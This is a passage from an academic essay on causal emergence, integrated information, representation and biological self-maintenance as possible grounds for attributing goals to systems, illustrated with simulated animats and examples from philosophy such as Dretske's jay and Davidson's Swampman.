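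These shares depend on the path, because grouping states in a different order can assign them to different levels. Hoel recommends the longest path from the micro level to the grouping with the highest score, and leaves open how to combine several paths. The number of possible groupings also grows so fast that a full search is impossible for large systems.

The revised theory handles some of Eberhardt and Lee's objections better than the first version did. Hoel discards any grouping that misrepresents how the system moves over the next five steps from any starting state. A grouping would fail this test if states in the same group had different probabilities of leading to other groups. In the three-state example, the test accepts the group of states 1 and 2, and the new measure favours that group whether calculated over one step or two. But two patterns of neural activity that both count as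 thirst are unlikely to have exactly the same consequences, so a strict test might reject the groups that matter for goals. Hoel suggests that relaxing the requirement may reveal more emergence, but this would bring back some of the ambiguity.

Hoel accepts that causal emergence disappears if every micro state has exactly one effect and no two share an effect. The world might be like this at the smallest scale, with all the uncertainty in our models. Hoel replies that this could hold only for a closed model of the entire universe, which would contain no causation because nobody could intervene on it from outside. This is a reasonable defence of causal models in science, but it also means that an ordinary system's macro level may owe some of its advantage to influences from the system's surroundings that the model leaves out.

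### What a whole predicts beyond its parts

Fernando Rosas and colleagues proposed a different kind of causal emergence in 2020. Instead of comparing two descriptions, they ask whether a feature of the whole system predicts its own future better than the parts do when taken one at a time. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, give the basic test:

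Ψ = (information the feature has about its own future) − (sum of the information each part has about that future)

If Ψ is above zero, the feature is emergent. Suppose A and B are two on-off elements, and the feature is whether they match. At each step the pair moves at random to one of the two states that preserve this feature, so the feature predicts its own future perfectly. If all four states are equally common, the feature gives 1 bit of information about its own future, while A alone and B alone give none, so Ψ is 1. The feature also gives no information about whether A or B will be on next, which Rosas and colleagues call causal decoupling. If a feature predicts the future of individual parts better than the parts themselves do, they call it downward causation.

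The first version of Hoel's theory gives the opposite result for this pair. Grouping its four states into "match" and "differ" produces two groups of equal size, and the effective information is 1 bit at both levels.

Ψ can miss emergence in large systems. If ten parts carry the same information, the test subtracts it ten times, so Ψ may be negative even when the whole predicts something that no part can. Sas and colleagues correct this by adding the repeated information back in stages, starting with what all the parts share. They report that the corrected measures detect emergence in simulated flocks and in data from real ones.

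The main difficulty for intrinsic causation is that the test uses observed statistics. Sas and colleagues note that such measures capture statistical dependence, not causal mechanisms. Hoel objects that in a ring of elements that copy each other, the result depends on how varied the starting states were, even though each element fully determines the next. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches by splitting effective information, which is calculated from interventions, into what each element contributes alone and what several contribute only together. For A and B, this method would attribute the whole bit to the two elements acting together.

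Researchers had not agreed on one measure by 2026. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, point out that the existing criteria can rank the same system differently. In their framework, emergence means that a chosen property improves under a chosen grouping, so it depends on the observer who chooses both. Always selecting the grouping with the highest value reduces this dependence, but someone must still choose the property, and several groupings may be equally good. Causal emergence therefore doesn't identify a level that belongs to the system itself unless there is an independent reason to prefer one measure.

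### An agent built from 72 gates

Integrated information theory offers such a reason, because it selects the level at which a system constrains itself most as a unified whole. In *Can the macro beat the micro?*, Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016) extended the comparison of levels from effective information to integrated information. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) applied this comparison to an agent that acts.

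The researchers started with the best animat in the hardest block-catching task and called its three hidden elements A, B and C. They replaced each hidden element and each motor with a "black box" of 10 to 17 simple logic gates that together do what the original element did. Including the sensors, the resulting system has 72 micro elements.

A black box needs four updates of its gates to do what the original element did in one. At the macro level, its state depends only on the state of its output gate at every fourth update. The blocks move only once every four updates, and the motors stay off in between, so the new animat behaves exactly like the old one.

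The 43 gates inside A, B and C form the core. Albantakis and colleagues calculated its integrated information both as 43 gates and as three units, using the older measure Φ:

| | 43 gates | Three units |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms of one element | 43 | 3 |
| Mechanisms of several elements | 12 | 2 |
| Average strength of a mechanism | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Φ | 0.032 | 0.213 |

At both levels, the weakest cut severs the same connection inside B, between an input gate and the only gate that receives its signal. This affects just two mechanisms among the 43 gates, but among the three units it changes how B responds to A and C, so it also disturbs constraints that involve them. Because the researchers always cut connections between gates, even when calculating the macro value, they could not raise that value simply by hiding weak connections inside the units.

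The higher value comes from constraints that take several updates to pass from one box to another, so they don't appear in an analysis of single updates. It doesn't come from averaging away noise, since every gate is deterministic. Under the 2025 revision of the theory, however, that determinism would give both levels a score of zero.

The macro level also supplied a cause that Albantakis and colleagues could not find at the micro level. They used the measure of actual causation that Juel and colleagues had applied to other animats. At one step the animat moves left, which means that its first motor is on and its second is off. The table gives the strongest cause of each event:

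| Event | Cause one gate update earlier | Cause one macro step earlier |
|---|---|---|
| First motor on | two gates, both on (2.0 bits) | a sensor, A and C (1.30 bits) |
| Second motor off | one gate, off (0.415 bits) | A (0.25 bits) |
| Both together: "move left" | none | the same sensor, A and C (0.35 bits) |

The gates explain separately why one motor was on and why the other was off, but not why the two happened together. Because the movement is this combination, Albantakis and colleagues conclude that only the macro level gives a causal account of the action. They accept that the action could be predicted from the gates alone.

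The comparison isn't quite fair to the micro level, because the micro column covers one gate update and the macro column covers four. The output gates of the two motors have no common inputs one update earlier, so nothing there could be a joint cause. Four updates earlier, the signals to both motors come partly from A's output gate. A reductionist could therefore look for the joint cause by following the same gates over four updates. Albantakis and colleagues would probably answer that this is already a macro description in time. That is true under their definitions, but it means the micro analysis missed the joint cause because it covered too few updates, not because the cause involved anything beyond the gates.

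Tracing the causes of the movement back through the gates, update by update, also points to the macro structure. The total causal strength peaks at every fourth update, in the output gates of A, B and C, because signals between the boxes have to pass through them. Albantakis and colleagues suggest using such peaks to find promising groupings in other systems. The method is useful, but it also shows how much of the macro structure one can recover from the micro level.

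The researchers designed the agent to have this structure and its environment to change at the pace of its macro units. Their example shows that a macro level can have more integrated information than the micro level beneath it, but not that evolution tends to produce such agents, which they planned to investigate. They also did not search all the possible groupings, because there are too many. They showed that larger sets have a Φ of zero, but acknowledged that a smaller set of gates, or a level between the gates and the three units, might have a Φ above 0.213. If so, the border of the agent's core would be somewhere else according to the theory, and the three units that jointly caused it to move left might not be the system that could have a goal.

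## Whether internal states represent anything for the system

A goal is normally about something outside the system that has it. A thirsty dog wants water, and to find it, the dog needs internal states that carry information about where the water is. The usual evidence for such representations is that an observer can infer facts about the world from a system's internal states. Neuroscientists often do this by decoding, in which they train a program to predict from recorded brain activity what a person or animal was looking at. The better the predictions, the more information the activity must have contained.

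### Information beyond the senses

A digital camera's memory matches the scene in front of it in great detail, but it would be odd to say that the camera represents the scene to itself. As Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, argue, it merely stores what reaches its light sensor. They propose to count only the information that internal states add once we know the sensor readings:

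R = H(environment | sensors) − H(environment | sensors and internal states)

H is again entropy in bits, conditional on whatever follows the bar. The camera scores zero because its internal state only repeats the sensor reading. Suppose a block is equally likely to drift left or right, and the present sensor reading gives no information about which. If a hidden element is always on for blocks drifting right and off for blocks drifting left, R is 1 bit. If the element matches the drift nine times in ten, R is 0.53 bits.

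Marstaller and colleagues applied this measure to simulated agents similar to Albantakis's animats, but with four sensors and ten hidden elements. The agents had to catch blocks of size 2 and avoid blocks of size 4. They described the environment by four features: whether any sensor was on, whether the block was to the agent's left or right, whether it was small or large, and whether it was moving left or right. Across 200 evolutionary runs with networks of logic gates, average R rose along with fitness, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.55 at the end. The internal states carried more information about the situation two steps earlier than about the present one, which fits a task that requires comparing successive sensor readings.

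Another 200 runs used artificial neural networks, whose elements add up weighted inputs. Marstaller and colleagues found no significant correlation between R and fitness in these runs, although the best network handled 77 of 80 blocks correctly. This result may be partly an artefact of how they calculated R. The networks' hidden elements take a continuous range of values, which the researchers reduced to on or off before the calculation. They argue that this introduces no bias, but it can discard information.

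According to Albantakis, these larger agents reached only about 0.6 bits. The maximum was 3 bits, because the sensors already determine whether any sensor is on. A single element would give 0.6 bits if it tracked one evenly balanced feature correctly about 92% of the time. Albantakis concludes that the agents needed little information about these categories beyond what their sensors supplied. But a low score could also mean that they tracked something outside the listed categories, such as whether the block would land on them if they stayed put.

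Simple devices can also score above zero fairly easily. In this task, a camera that kept its previous picture usually would, because two successive pictures show which way a block is drifting. The thermostat's switch would also score above zero. At 68 degrees Fahrenheit, between its two thresholds, the room might be warming or cooling. If the switch is closed, the boiler is on and the room is warming, so the switch's position provides up to 1 bit that the temperature doesn't. But this correlation exists only because the switch makes the room warm up. If the switch was open and someone warmed the room from 67 to 69 degrees with a separate heater, the switch would stay open even though the room was warming.

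### Whether the system uses the information

Albantakis objects that an observer has to choose the categories, and also points out that information an observer can read from a system may play no part in what the system does. Marstaller and colleagues concede the first point, writing that their four features reveal a bias in what they, as experimenters, take to matter. On whether the system uses the information, *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* (2015) describes R as a measure that correlates with fitness but is in principle separate from performance.

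Decoding has the same weaknesses. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, note that we could tell the time of day from a tree's shadow, but that doesn't mean the shadow encodes the time for the tree. They also ask which part of a brain to decode, and whether to read single neurons or large groups. Successful decoding doesn't settle either question, because it may be possible in many places and at many scales.

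Intervening on an internal state can show whether the system uses it. Suppose two hidden elements are both on exactly when the block drifts right, but only one connects to the motors. Each has an R of 1 bit. If we switch off the connected element while a block is drifting right, the agent moves as it would for a block drifting left. Switching off the other element changes nothing. Marstaller and colleagues describe a cruder version of this test, which looks for elements that do nothing by forcing each one on or off and checking whether fitness changes. To show that an agent uses an element as a sign of direction, we would need to show that flipping the element affects behaviour in the same way as reversing the block. We would also need to show that reversing the block changes the element, to rule out the thermostat's situation, where the influence runs the other way.

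These tests deal with the objection about use, but not the one about categories. A block that drifts right tends to reach the agent's left sensor before its right one. An element might therefore be on both when the block is drifting right and when the left sensor came on first. Flipping the element has the same effect under either description, so we can't use the result to determine which description gives the element's content.

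### Causing something because of what it means

A state can carry information and cause behaviour without the information having anything to do with the effect. Fred Dretske illustrated this with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The glass would break even if the words she sang meant something else or nothing at all, because only the sound breaks it. In the same way, a hidden element switches on a motor because of how the two are connected, and would do so whatever the element correlated with. Albantakis makes a similar point about a neuron that fires whenever someone sees a picture of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The neuron receives only electrical signals from other neurons, and none of them contains the meaning "Jennifer Aniston".

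Dretske's answer, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), is that content can explain how a state came to have its effect:

1. An internal state indicates a condition in the world, meaning that in the animal's normal surroundings the state occurs only when the condition holds.
2. A certain movement brings a benefit, or avoids a harm, when that condition holds.
3. Learning therefore strengthens the connection from the state to the movement.
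4. The state now causes the movement partly because of what it indicated, and it has acquired the function of indicating it.

One of his examples is a jay that eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and gets sick. Afterwards, the internal state that occurs when the jay sees such a butterfly makes it avoid the butterfly. Learning would not have connected this state to avoidance if the state had occurred in response to nourishing butterflies, whereas the soprano's glass would have broken whatever her words meant.

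Dretske distinguishes between what triggers an event and what structured the system so that the trigger has this effect. In a heating system with a thermostat, a fall in temperature triggers the boiler, but an electrician structured the system by wiring the thermostat's switch to the boiler rather than, say, to a garage door. The electrician chose that switch because it indicates temperature, so what it indicates matters here too, but only because of the electrician's purposes. When an animal learns, its internal connections change without anyone outside having to arrange them.

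By this standard, what the simulated agents' states indicate doesn't explain their behaviour, because their wiring never changes during their lives. Dretske held that natural selection can explain why a population consists of individuals with a certain wiring, but not why any one of them has it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan is more permissive. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she argues that a thing's function is what its ancestors did that helped them to be copied, as pumping blood did for hearts. A state represents the condition that must hold for the mechanisms that use it to perform their functions in the normal way. An element that makes an agent move right could therefore represent a block drifting right, if earlier agents with this wiring left more copies because they moved right when blocks did. This account applies whether or not the agent has an integrated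 core.

Millikan's account doesn't require a state to correlate closely with what it represents. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Most slaps could be false alarms and a slap would still represent danger, because only the slaps that accompanied real danger explain why beavers evolved to respond to slaps. A state could therefore have an R close to zero and still represent something.

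### A creature without a history

Dretske's and Millikan's accounts both imply that an exact physical copy of a person would have no internal states that represent anything if it had no history of learning or evolution. Many philosophers reject this consequence. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning destroying his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning a nearby dead tree into such a copy. The copy, known as Swampman, walks home and seems to recognise Davidson's friends. Davidson agreed that it would have no thoughts. Yet any intervention on Swampman's brain would have the same effects as the same intervention on Davidson's.

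A simpler version replaces the man with an animat. If a random genome produced, in a single step, the same network that another line had evolved over 60,000 generations, the two animats would have the same transition table and catch the same blocks. On Millikan's account, though, only the evolved one would have states that represent blocks.

Millikan accepts this kind of result. She is trying to discover what representations in the actual world are, much as chemists discovered what water is, so she doesn't think intuitions about an imaginary creature count against her theory. That is a reasonable defence against the Swampman objection. Dretske's account also makes the result less drastic, because Swampman would start to acquire representations as soon as it learned something.

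A more serious objection is that past events don't directly cause present behaviour. When the jay sees a butterfly today, last week's sickness affects it only through the connections that learning left in its brain, and those connections would work the same way if they had arisen by chance. Dretske would reply that this objection misidentifies what needs explaining. He takes behaviour to be the whole process in which an internal state causes a movement, so explaining the behaviour means explaining why this state causes this movement. In the jay's case, the explanation does lie in the past.

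This explains how the jay's wiring came about. But what the jay's state indicated last week has no mechanism today apart from the wiring it produced, so it doesn't meet Albantakis's requirement for what can matter to a system. A supporter of Dretske can reject that requirement, but can't meet it by appealing to the jay's history.

### Meaning as a structure of constraints

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi accept that evolution and learning shaped the brain's connections, and that the environment is therefore partly responsible for what experiences mean. But they think this explains only how meaning arose, and that the meaning itself lies entirely in how the parts of a complex constrain one another now.

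A complex's causal structure consists of the constraints its mechanisms exert and the relations between them. Mechanisms are related when the past or next states they specify match on the elements they share. The meaning of a complex's state is this structure. A stimulus can trigger the state, but the state would have the same meaning if it arose in a dream.

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's main example is a woman, Alice, who sees that a house is on fire and texts Bob. The message can arrive without error and still convey almost nothing if Bob doesn't know the language. In their view, Alice communicates her meaning only if the message triggers a structure in Bob that resembles hers. They also imagine a perfect code between two people in which every state of one leads to a different state of the other, but whenever the sender thinks "gnat" the receiver thinks "tang". No information is lost in the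 engineering sense, but the meanings differ because, on this account, they depend on each person's own structure and not on how the two people's states correspond.

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi argue that a symbol needs somebody to interpret it, whereas Alice's experience has its meaning for her without an outside interpreter. Their argument depends on the theory's claim that the meaning of an experience is how it feels. That claim is plausible for pain or thirst, but less so for the thought that a particular house is on fire, because the thought concerns a house as well as Alice. Someone who accepts the causal analysis but not the claim about feeling would need another reason to call the structure a meaning.

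The difference from Millikan's view is clearest for unconscious states that serve a function. Circuits in Alice's hypothalamus and brainstem monitor and regulate her blood pressure. Interventions would presumably show that these circuits use information about it, and their evolutionary history gives them that function. On Millikan's account, some of their states could represent blood pressure. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi hold that the states have no meaning for Alice because the circuits lie outside her main complex. They reach the same conclusion about a computer whose memory contains a readable description of a burning house. But if a training process had strengthened the computer's connections because of what its internal states indicated, Dretske's reasons for attributing content to the jay might also apply to the computer.

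### Triggering and perception in a simulated system

In *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024) turn the idea into a calculation and apply it to two small simulated systems. Each system has 13 noisy on-off units in three levels. The eight bottom units mostly copy eight outside sensors. Each of the four detectors in the middle level reads five neighbouring bottom units. The single top unit usually switches on if any detector is on. Units also connect to themselves, neighbouring bottom units influence each other, and the top unit sends signals back down.

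The systems differ only in the patterns that activate their detectors:

| Pattern on five neighbouring units | Detectors in B1 | Detectors in B2 |
|---|---|---|
| off, on, on, on, off | respond | respond |
| off, on, on, off, off | respond | don't respond |
| off, off, on, on, off | respond | don't respond |
| off, off, on, off, off | don't respond | respond |

The researchers describe B1 as detecting segments (two or three adjacent "on" units with "off" units around them) and B2 as detecting a centred pattern with an odd number of "on" units.

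They first analysed B1 with its sensors disconnected and every unit off, and still found 115 mechanisms, 54,432 relations between them, and a Φ of 404.44. A complete calculation was infeasible, so they included only selected mechanisms and only relations among up to three of them. They also assumed, without testing it, that no overlapping set of elements was more integrated. The figures are therefore inexact, but they illustrate that a system can have a rich structure when nothing outside is affecting it.

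With the sensors connected, one can ask how far a stimulus caused the state of each mechanism:

triggering coefficient = log₂(p/q) / log₂(1/q)

Here p is the probability of the mechanism's state after this stimulus, and q is its average probability over all possible stimuli, weighted equally. The coefficient is 1 if the stimulus makes the state certain and 0 if it makes the state no more likely than average. When Mayner and colleagues gave B1 a stimulus containing a segment of three, the top unit came on with a coefficient of 0.83. Their figures imply that the unit is on about 87% of the time after this stimulus, compared with about 44% on average.

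They define perception by weighting each part of the causal structure by how far the stimulus triggered it. For a single mechanism, the perception value is its triggering coefficient times its integrated information. The total for the whole structure, including the relations, is its perceptual richness. A mechanism adds nothing if the stimulus triggers it but it makes no irreducible difference within the system. It also adds nothing if it has a strong effect but the stimulus did nothing to trigger it, as might happen in a dream.

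In the most revealing test, both systems received a stimulus that turned on three adjacent sensors. Every unit in B1 was in the same state as its counterpart in B2, so the systems could not be told apart by their activity alone. But their causal structures differed, because the detectors would have responded differently to other patterns. Mayner and colleagues conclude that B1 interprets the stimulus as a segment and B2 as a centred odd pattern.

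This result gives the intrinsic account an advantage over measures such as R, which depend on the states a system actually visits. But the researchers supplied the label "segment" for one of the structures. The sensors are outside the system, so the structure consists only of constraints among the 13 units. As with the thermostat's control mechanism, someone could replace the eight light sensors with eight microphones that affected the units in the same way, and the structure could stay the same. The structure might determine which of its own states a system can distinguish, but not which things in the world those states are about.

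### Matching an environment

Mayner and colleagues try to reconnect meaning to the world by comparing how a system responds to different environments. They present a series of stimuli and combine all the structures these trigger in the system, counting a part only once if it recurs. The total, which they call perceptual differentiation, is high if the structures are rich and varied. They define matching as how much higher this total is, on average, for stimuli from an environment than for random stimuli.

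The researchers tested B1 and B2 in two simulated environments. One tended to produce segments of two and three, and the other segments of three and single points. Over 32 trials of four stimuli each, B1 matched the first environment better and B2 matched the second better. This confirms that the measure behaves as intended, though the result was hardly in doubt, since the researchers had built each system to detect the patterns common in one of the environments. They expect evolution and learning to produce matching too, but the experiment didn't test that.

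Evidence from real brains is less direct, because nobody can calculate their causal structures. Mayner and colleagues cite earlier brain scans that showed more varied activity when people watched a film than when they watched television noise, and more when the film was in order than when it was scrambled. Random noise contains more information in an engineer's sense, so these results suggest that variety in the stimulus alone doesn't explain the variety in brain activity. But most theories of perception would also predict more varied brain activity when people can follow a film.

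Matching partly avoids the problem Albantakis raises, that an observer chooses the categories. To calculate R, the experimenters had to list features such as the size and direction of a block. To estimate matching, they only need to present stimuli and record the system's responses. They could in principle also search for the stimuli that produce the most varied responses, which might reveal distinctions that matter in an unfamiliar animal and that no human would have thought to list.

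An observer still has to decide which stimuli fairly represent the environment. Mayner and colleagues also say that their measure of differentiation is defined for an observer and has no single correct version, unlike the quantities they use for consciousness itself. So matching is an extrinsic description of the relation between a system and its surroundings, even though the causal structures it compares may be intrinsic. A high matching value also doesn't show that any particular state represents any particular thing.

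### What could make a state wrong

A jay that has learned to avoid monarch butterflies may also avoid viceroys, which look similar. In Dretske's example viceroys are good to eat, so the jay is making a mistake. If an internal state could never be wrong about the world, it is hard to see in what sense it would represent the world.

Marstaller and colleagues agree that representations, unlike sensor readings, can misrepresent. But we can't use R to identify the errors. A hidden element that matches the direction of a block's drift nine times in ten has an R of 0.53 bits, and so does one that matches it only one time in ten, because we can learn just as much from the second by reading it in reverse. Somebody has to decide which direction "on" stands for before we can call any occasion an error.

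Mayner and colleagues describe three ways B1 might receive the same pattern of three adjacent "on" sensors: a process in the environment might produce segments of three, two segments of two might overlap by one sensor, or the sensors might switch on at random. When B1 responds with the same state in all three cases, its causal structure is the same, and so is the meaning. But only the first case has a process that produces segments of three for the state to refer to. They conclude that meaning doesn't require reference to the world, and that the relation between an experience and its surroundings is more like an adaptation that works well enough.

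But nothing in B1 makes the second and third cases errors, because three adjacent sensors are on each time. B1 would be wrong only if its state represented the process that produced the pattern, and we have no reason to attribute that content to it rather than the simpler content about the sensors.

The triggering coefficient doesn't supply the missing standard either, because a triggered state can be mistaken. If monarchs and viceroys both produce the jay's state with certainty, the coefficient is 1 for each. A state that nothing outside triggered can also happen to be right, as when someone dreams that it is raining while it is raining. The coefficient can still help to distinguish perceiving from dreaming, because a stimulus does little to bring about the states in a dream.

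Accounts based on history do much better here, because a state can fail to perform its function. If learning recruited the jay's state to indicate poisonous butterflies, the state fails when a harmless butterfly produces it. However, the state also indicated butterflies with orange and black wings. If that is its content, the jay represents the viceroy correctly, even though it misses a meal. Millikan could answer that avoiding these butterflies helped the jay only because they were poisonous, so the state represents the presence of poison. This is probably the best reason to prefer her account, although it depends on how the state was useful in the past.

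Action may offer a way to find errors without relying on history. Mayner and colleagues note that a system that can move or explore could distinguish two overlapping segments from a real segment of three, and might then lose the unit that responds to threes. Such a system would be correcting itself in a way a passive observer couldn't. But a change in response to new evidence is a correction only if the new state is better than the old one. A system could also replace an accurate state with an inaccurate one, and the transition table would describe both changes in the same terms.

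One could combine the two approaches by using a system's present causal structure to determine what it can distinguish, and its history to determine what its states are supposed to be about. Whether a state is right would then depend partly on things outside the system, which is acceptable. A dog that expects water in its bowl is wrong if the bowl is empty, even though the bowl is outside the dog. But the standard that makes the expectation about water rather than the colour of the bowl should belong to the dog, and on the combined view that standard still comes from the past. A present standard would need another source, such as what the dog has to do to stay alive.

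## Whether self-maintenance turns internal causes into goals

Causal constraint doesn't supply a standard of success for goals any more than it does for representations. For example, a dog that goes to its water bowl and finds it empty has failed to get water, but a transition table would record only what the dog does next.

One family of accounts bases the missing standard on the fact that living things must keep working to go on existing. A dog that stops drinking dies, so water is good for it regardless of what anyone thinks. This standard would also depend on an organism's present state rather than its history. A monarch butterfly makes a jay sick because of its poison, not its orange wings, and that is a fact about the jay's body today, however the jay came to avoid monarchs. The standard would apply even to Donald Davidson's Swampman, who has no history but would soon need water.

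### Parts that keep each other going

A self-maintaining system must help keep itself in existence, not just hold something steady. A thermostat holds a room near 20 degrees, but the warm room does nothing to preserve the thermostat. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, look for a circularity that is present in living things but not in thermostats.

They build on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who borrowed two of Aristotle's kinds of cause in *Life Itself* (1991). When something turns A into B, A is the material cause of B, and the thing that transforms it is the efficient cause. If an enzyme in a cell turns a sugar into another molecule, the sugar is the material cause and the enzyme is the efficient cause. Something also had to make the enzyme, so it has its own efficient cause, which has another, and so on. For a machine, this chain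 soon leads outside the machine, to a factory. Rosen defined an organism as a system closed to efficient causation, meaning that the system itself produces every efficient cause within it.

Montévil and Mossio find this too abstract, because it doesn't tell a biologist which things in a real cell are the efficient causes. They propose that these are constraints. Something is a constraint on a process, over a given stretch of time, if it meets two conditions:

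1. The process goes differently under its influence than it would otherwise.
2. The features that make this difference stay the same while the process runs.

An enzyme meets both conditions, since it speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. It binds briefly to other molecules during the reaction and eventually decays, but neither matters over the time the reaction takes. The sugar is not a constraint, because the reaction uses it up. This sense of "constraint" is narrower than that of integrated information theory, in which one element constrains another whenever it alters the probabilities of the other's states.

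Because constraints wear out, a cell has to replace or repair them. One constraint depends on another if the second channels the process that makes or repairs the first. Three constraints are enough for a much simplified cell:

| Constraint | What it channels | What its own upkeep depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ribosomes | the assembly of proteins, including enzymes | the membrane, which keeps their building materials together |
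| Enzymes that make lipids | the reactions that produce material for the membrane | ribosomes, which assemble the enzymes |
| Membrane | the flow of substances into and out of the cell | the enzymes that make lipids |

If a cell's enzymes stopped working, its membrane would hold for a while and then begin to leak. The building materials would drift away, and the cell could no longer make ribosomes or new enzymes. Montévil and Mossio define a set of constraints as closed if each member depends directly on another member and helps to maintain another, and the set doesn't split into two separate closed sets. The cell still exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. It may also rely on constraints it does nothing to maintain, such as a crevice that shelters it, and these count as part of its surroundings.

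The definition excludes some familiar cycles, such as the water cycle. Water passes from sea to cloud to rain to river and back to the sea, but each stage turns into the next instead of channelling it, and the sun and the ground shape the cycle from outside.

In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) used this kind of organisation to explain what a part is for. A heart has the function of pumping blood because the lungs, liver and veins could not last without it, nor it without them. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama point out that the standard also covers how fast a part should work. For example, someone who hasn't breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster than usual.

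One could object that self-maintenance is still only causation. A heart has effects whether it stops or keeps beating, and calling one outcome a failure seems to add a value that the chemistry doesn't contain. Defenders can answer that the system ceases to exist in one of these outcomes, and that this difference doesn't depend on an observer. This makes survival a less arbitrary standard than any other outcome an observer might pick. It doesn't show that the system ought to survive, but an account of goals needs only a standard that belongs to the system, which others may not care whether it meets.

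### How closure differs from integration

Closure and integration both involve loops, but the elements of an integrated network affect each other's states, whereas the parts of a closed set of constraints keep each other in existence. In a transition table, the existence of the elements is given, so the model of dividing yeast could have an integrated core although nothing in it built or replaced any part.

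Closure also gives a different way to find a system's border. El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite recommend using it for living things in *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology*. The membrane of the simplified cell falls inside the border because it both maintains other constraints and depends on them. Marshall and colleagues, by contrast, thought a fuller yeast model might show that the membrane is only a helpful background condition.

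The two methods share a difficulty, however, because whether something has a border depends on what surrounds it. Montévil and Mossio attribute closure only to the largest closed system in the available description, so a part of an organism doesn't count as a separate system. The same dependence on surroundings holds for a complex in integrated information theory. When two organisms directly depend on each other to survive, the largest closed system may contain both. Montévil and Mossio reply with a measure of how strongly a group of constraints tends towards closure, which lets them recognise borders within the larger system. But if borders come in degrees, it is less clear which system a goal belongs to.

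Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, make the stronger claim that interrelated parts form wholes with causal powers that can't be reduced to those of the parts. The standard of survival doesn't require this claim, because a cell either continues or falls apart even if its molecules do all the causing.

### What else an agent may need

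Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, asks how far an organism's actions are its own. He sets five conditions for agency: (1) there is a definite entity, (2) it has viable alternatives, (3) it is free to take at least two of them, (4) a non-random process inside it generates its "will", and (5) a different will of its own could lead it to act otherwise in similar circumstances. The 2025 revision of integrated information theory, by contrast, requires some uncertainty about the system's next state.

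Farnsworth then ranks organisms by how many goals they can handle: one for perception and homeostasis, two for selecting between actions, and more than two for learning that builds a model of oneself. This ranking is easier to apply than a calculation of integrated information, but it assumes we can already tell what a goal is. A thermostat also keeps one quantity steady, so the number of goals alone doesn't distinguish it from the simplest organisms. That distinction has to come from the condition that there be a definite entity.

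Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, defend the idea that a whole organism can cause its actions. They want to rule out three rival explanations, which attribute the action entirely to the environment, to some part of the organism, or to its smallest physical constituents. They propose eight criteria, each of which comes in degrees:

| Criterion | What it requires | Does integration cover it? |
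|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | a boundary that helps the system stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings | no |
| Persistence | lasting long enough to act, which organisms do by rebuilding themselves | no |
| Endogenous activity | activity that begins inside, not only in response to stimuli | only in part |
| Holistic integration | parts so interdependent that no single part or pathway determines the behaviour | yes |
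| Low-level indeterminacy | a smallest-scale state that doesn't fix what happens next | no |
| Multiple realisability | effects that depend on a pattern many detailed states could produce | no |
| Historicity | selection or learning that has shaped how the system responds | no |
| Agent-level normativity | things that are good or bad for the whole organism | no |

Potter and Mitchell think integrated information theory could help measure some aspects of agency, but that no single number could measure agency as a whole. Two systems might have quite different profiles. They also don't restrict agency to living things.

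The multiple realisability criterion repeats Erik Hoel's point about thermostats. The low-level indeterminacy criterion is open to the same doubt as the revision's demand for alternatives, because it makes a dog's agency depend on an unsettled question in physics. Thermodynamic autonomy, historicity and agent-level normativity go furthest beyond integration. A network of logic gates can be fully integrated and still depend on a power supply it doesn't control. We also can't learn from its wiring why it is wired that way, or whether any of its states are bad for it.

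Potter and Mitchell explain these last matters by natural selection. A food chemical means something good to a bacterium because its ancestors survived by swimming towards it. The standard applies to the whole organism because the whole organism survives and reproduces, or fails to. When single cells evolved into animals, most cells stopped reproducing independently, and selection began to favour whatever helped the animal. This is a reason to attribute a dog's goals to the whole dog rather than to a core that leaves out its senses and muscles.

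Their standard therefore differs from present self-maintenance. Suppose a chemical that used to signal food now comes mostly from a poison. By the historical standard, the chemical still means "good" to the bacterium, even though swimming towards it is now harmful. An account could combine the two standards, using history to determine what the bacterium takes the chemical to be and present needs to explain why the mistake matters. But that account would no longer be based only on how the system works now.

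### Goals that come from habits

Survival is also a very general aim, and much of what people want has little to do with it. Barandiaran and Rama argue that patterns of sensing and acting can maintain themselves, much as a metabolism does. They compare a habit to a river that deepens its bed, which then channels more water. Each repetition strengthens the things that support the habit, both connections in the nervous system and arrangements outside the body, such as how a person organizes a kitchen.

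They say a single habit of this kind is more like a parasite than an agent. Habits form an identity that an action can support or damage only when many of them depend on one another. For example, a teacher's habits of preparing, explaining and marking keep each other going, so the teacher has something at stake besides survival.

To explain how particular goals arise, Barandiaran and Rama start from the common idea that a goal is an attractor, a state that a system tends to move towards from many starting points, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. By itself, this idea implies that a system can never fail to reach its goal, because wherever it ends up is an attractor. It also implies that the final goal of every living thing is to die.

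Their solution is to treat goals as nested. Someone at a party wants ginger ale in a particular glass. If the fridge has none, the guest can try a shop and then a café, and if every attempt fails, can look for another way to enjoy the party. The smaller aims serve larger ones, up to keeping the whole web of habits going. Behaviour is goal-directed, on this account, only if the goal shapes all its stages:

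1. The goal has to play a part in starting or organising the behaviour. Someone who finds a 50-euro note in the street was not walking there in order to find it.
2. While acting, the agent must be able to correct for disturbances or find a way round obstacles.
3. Success must lead on to something else, and failure must lead the agent to adjust, try another method or give up in a way that affects its other goals.

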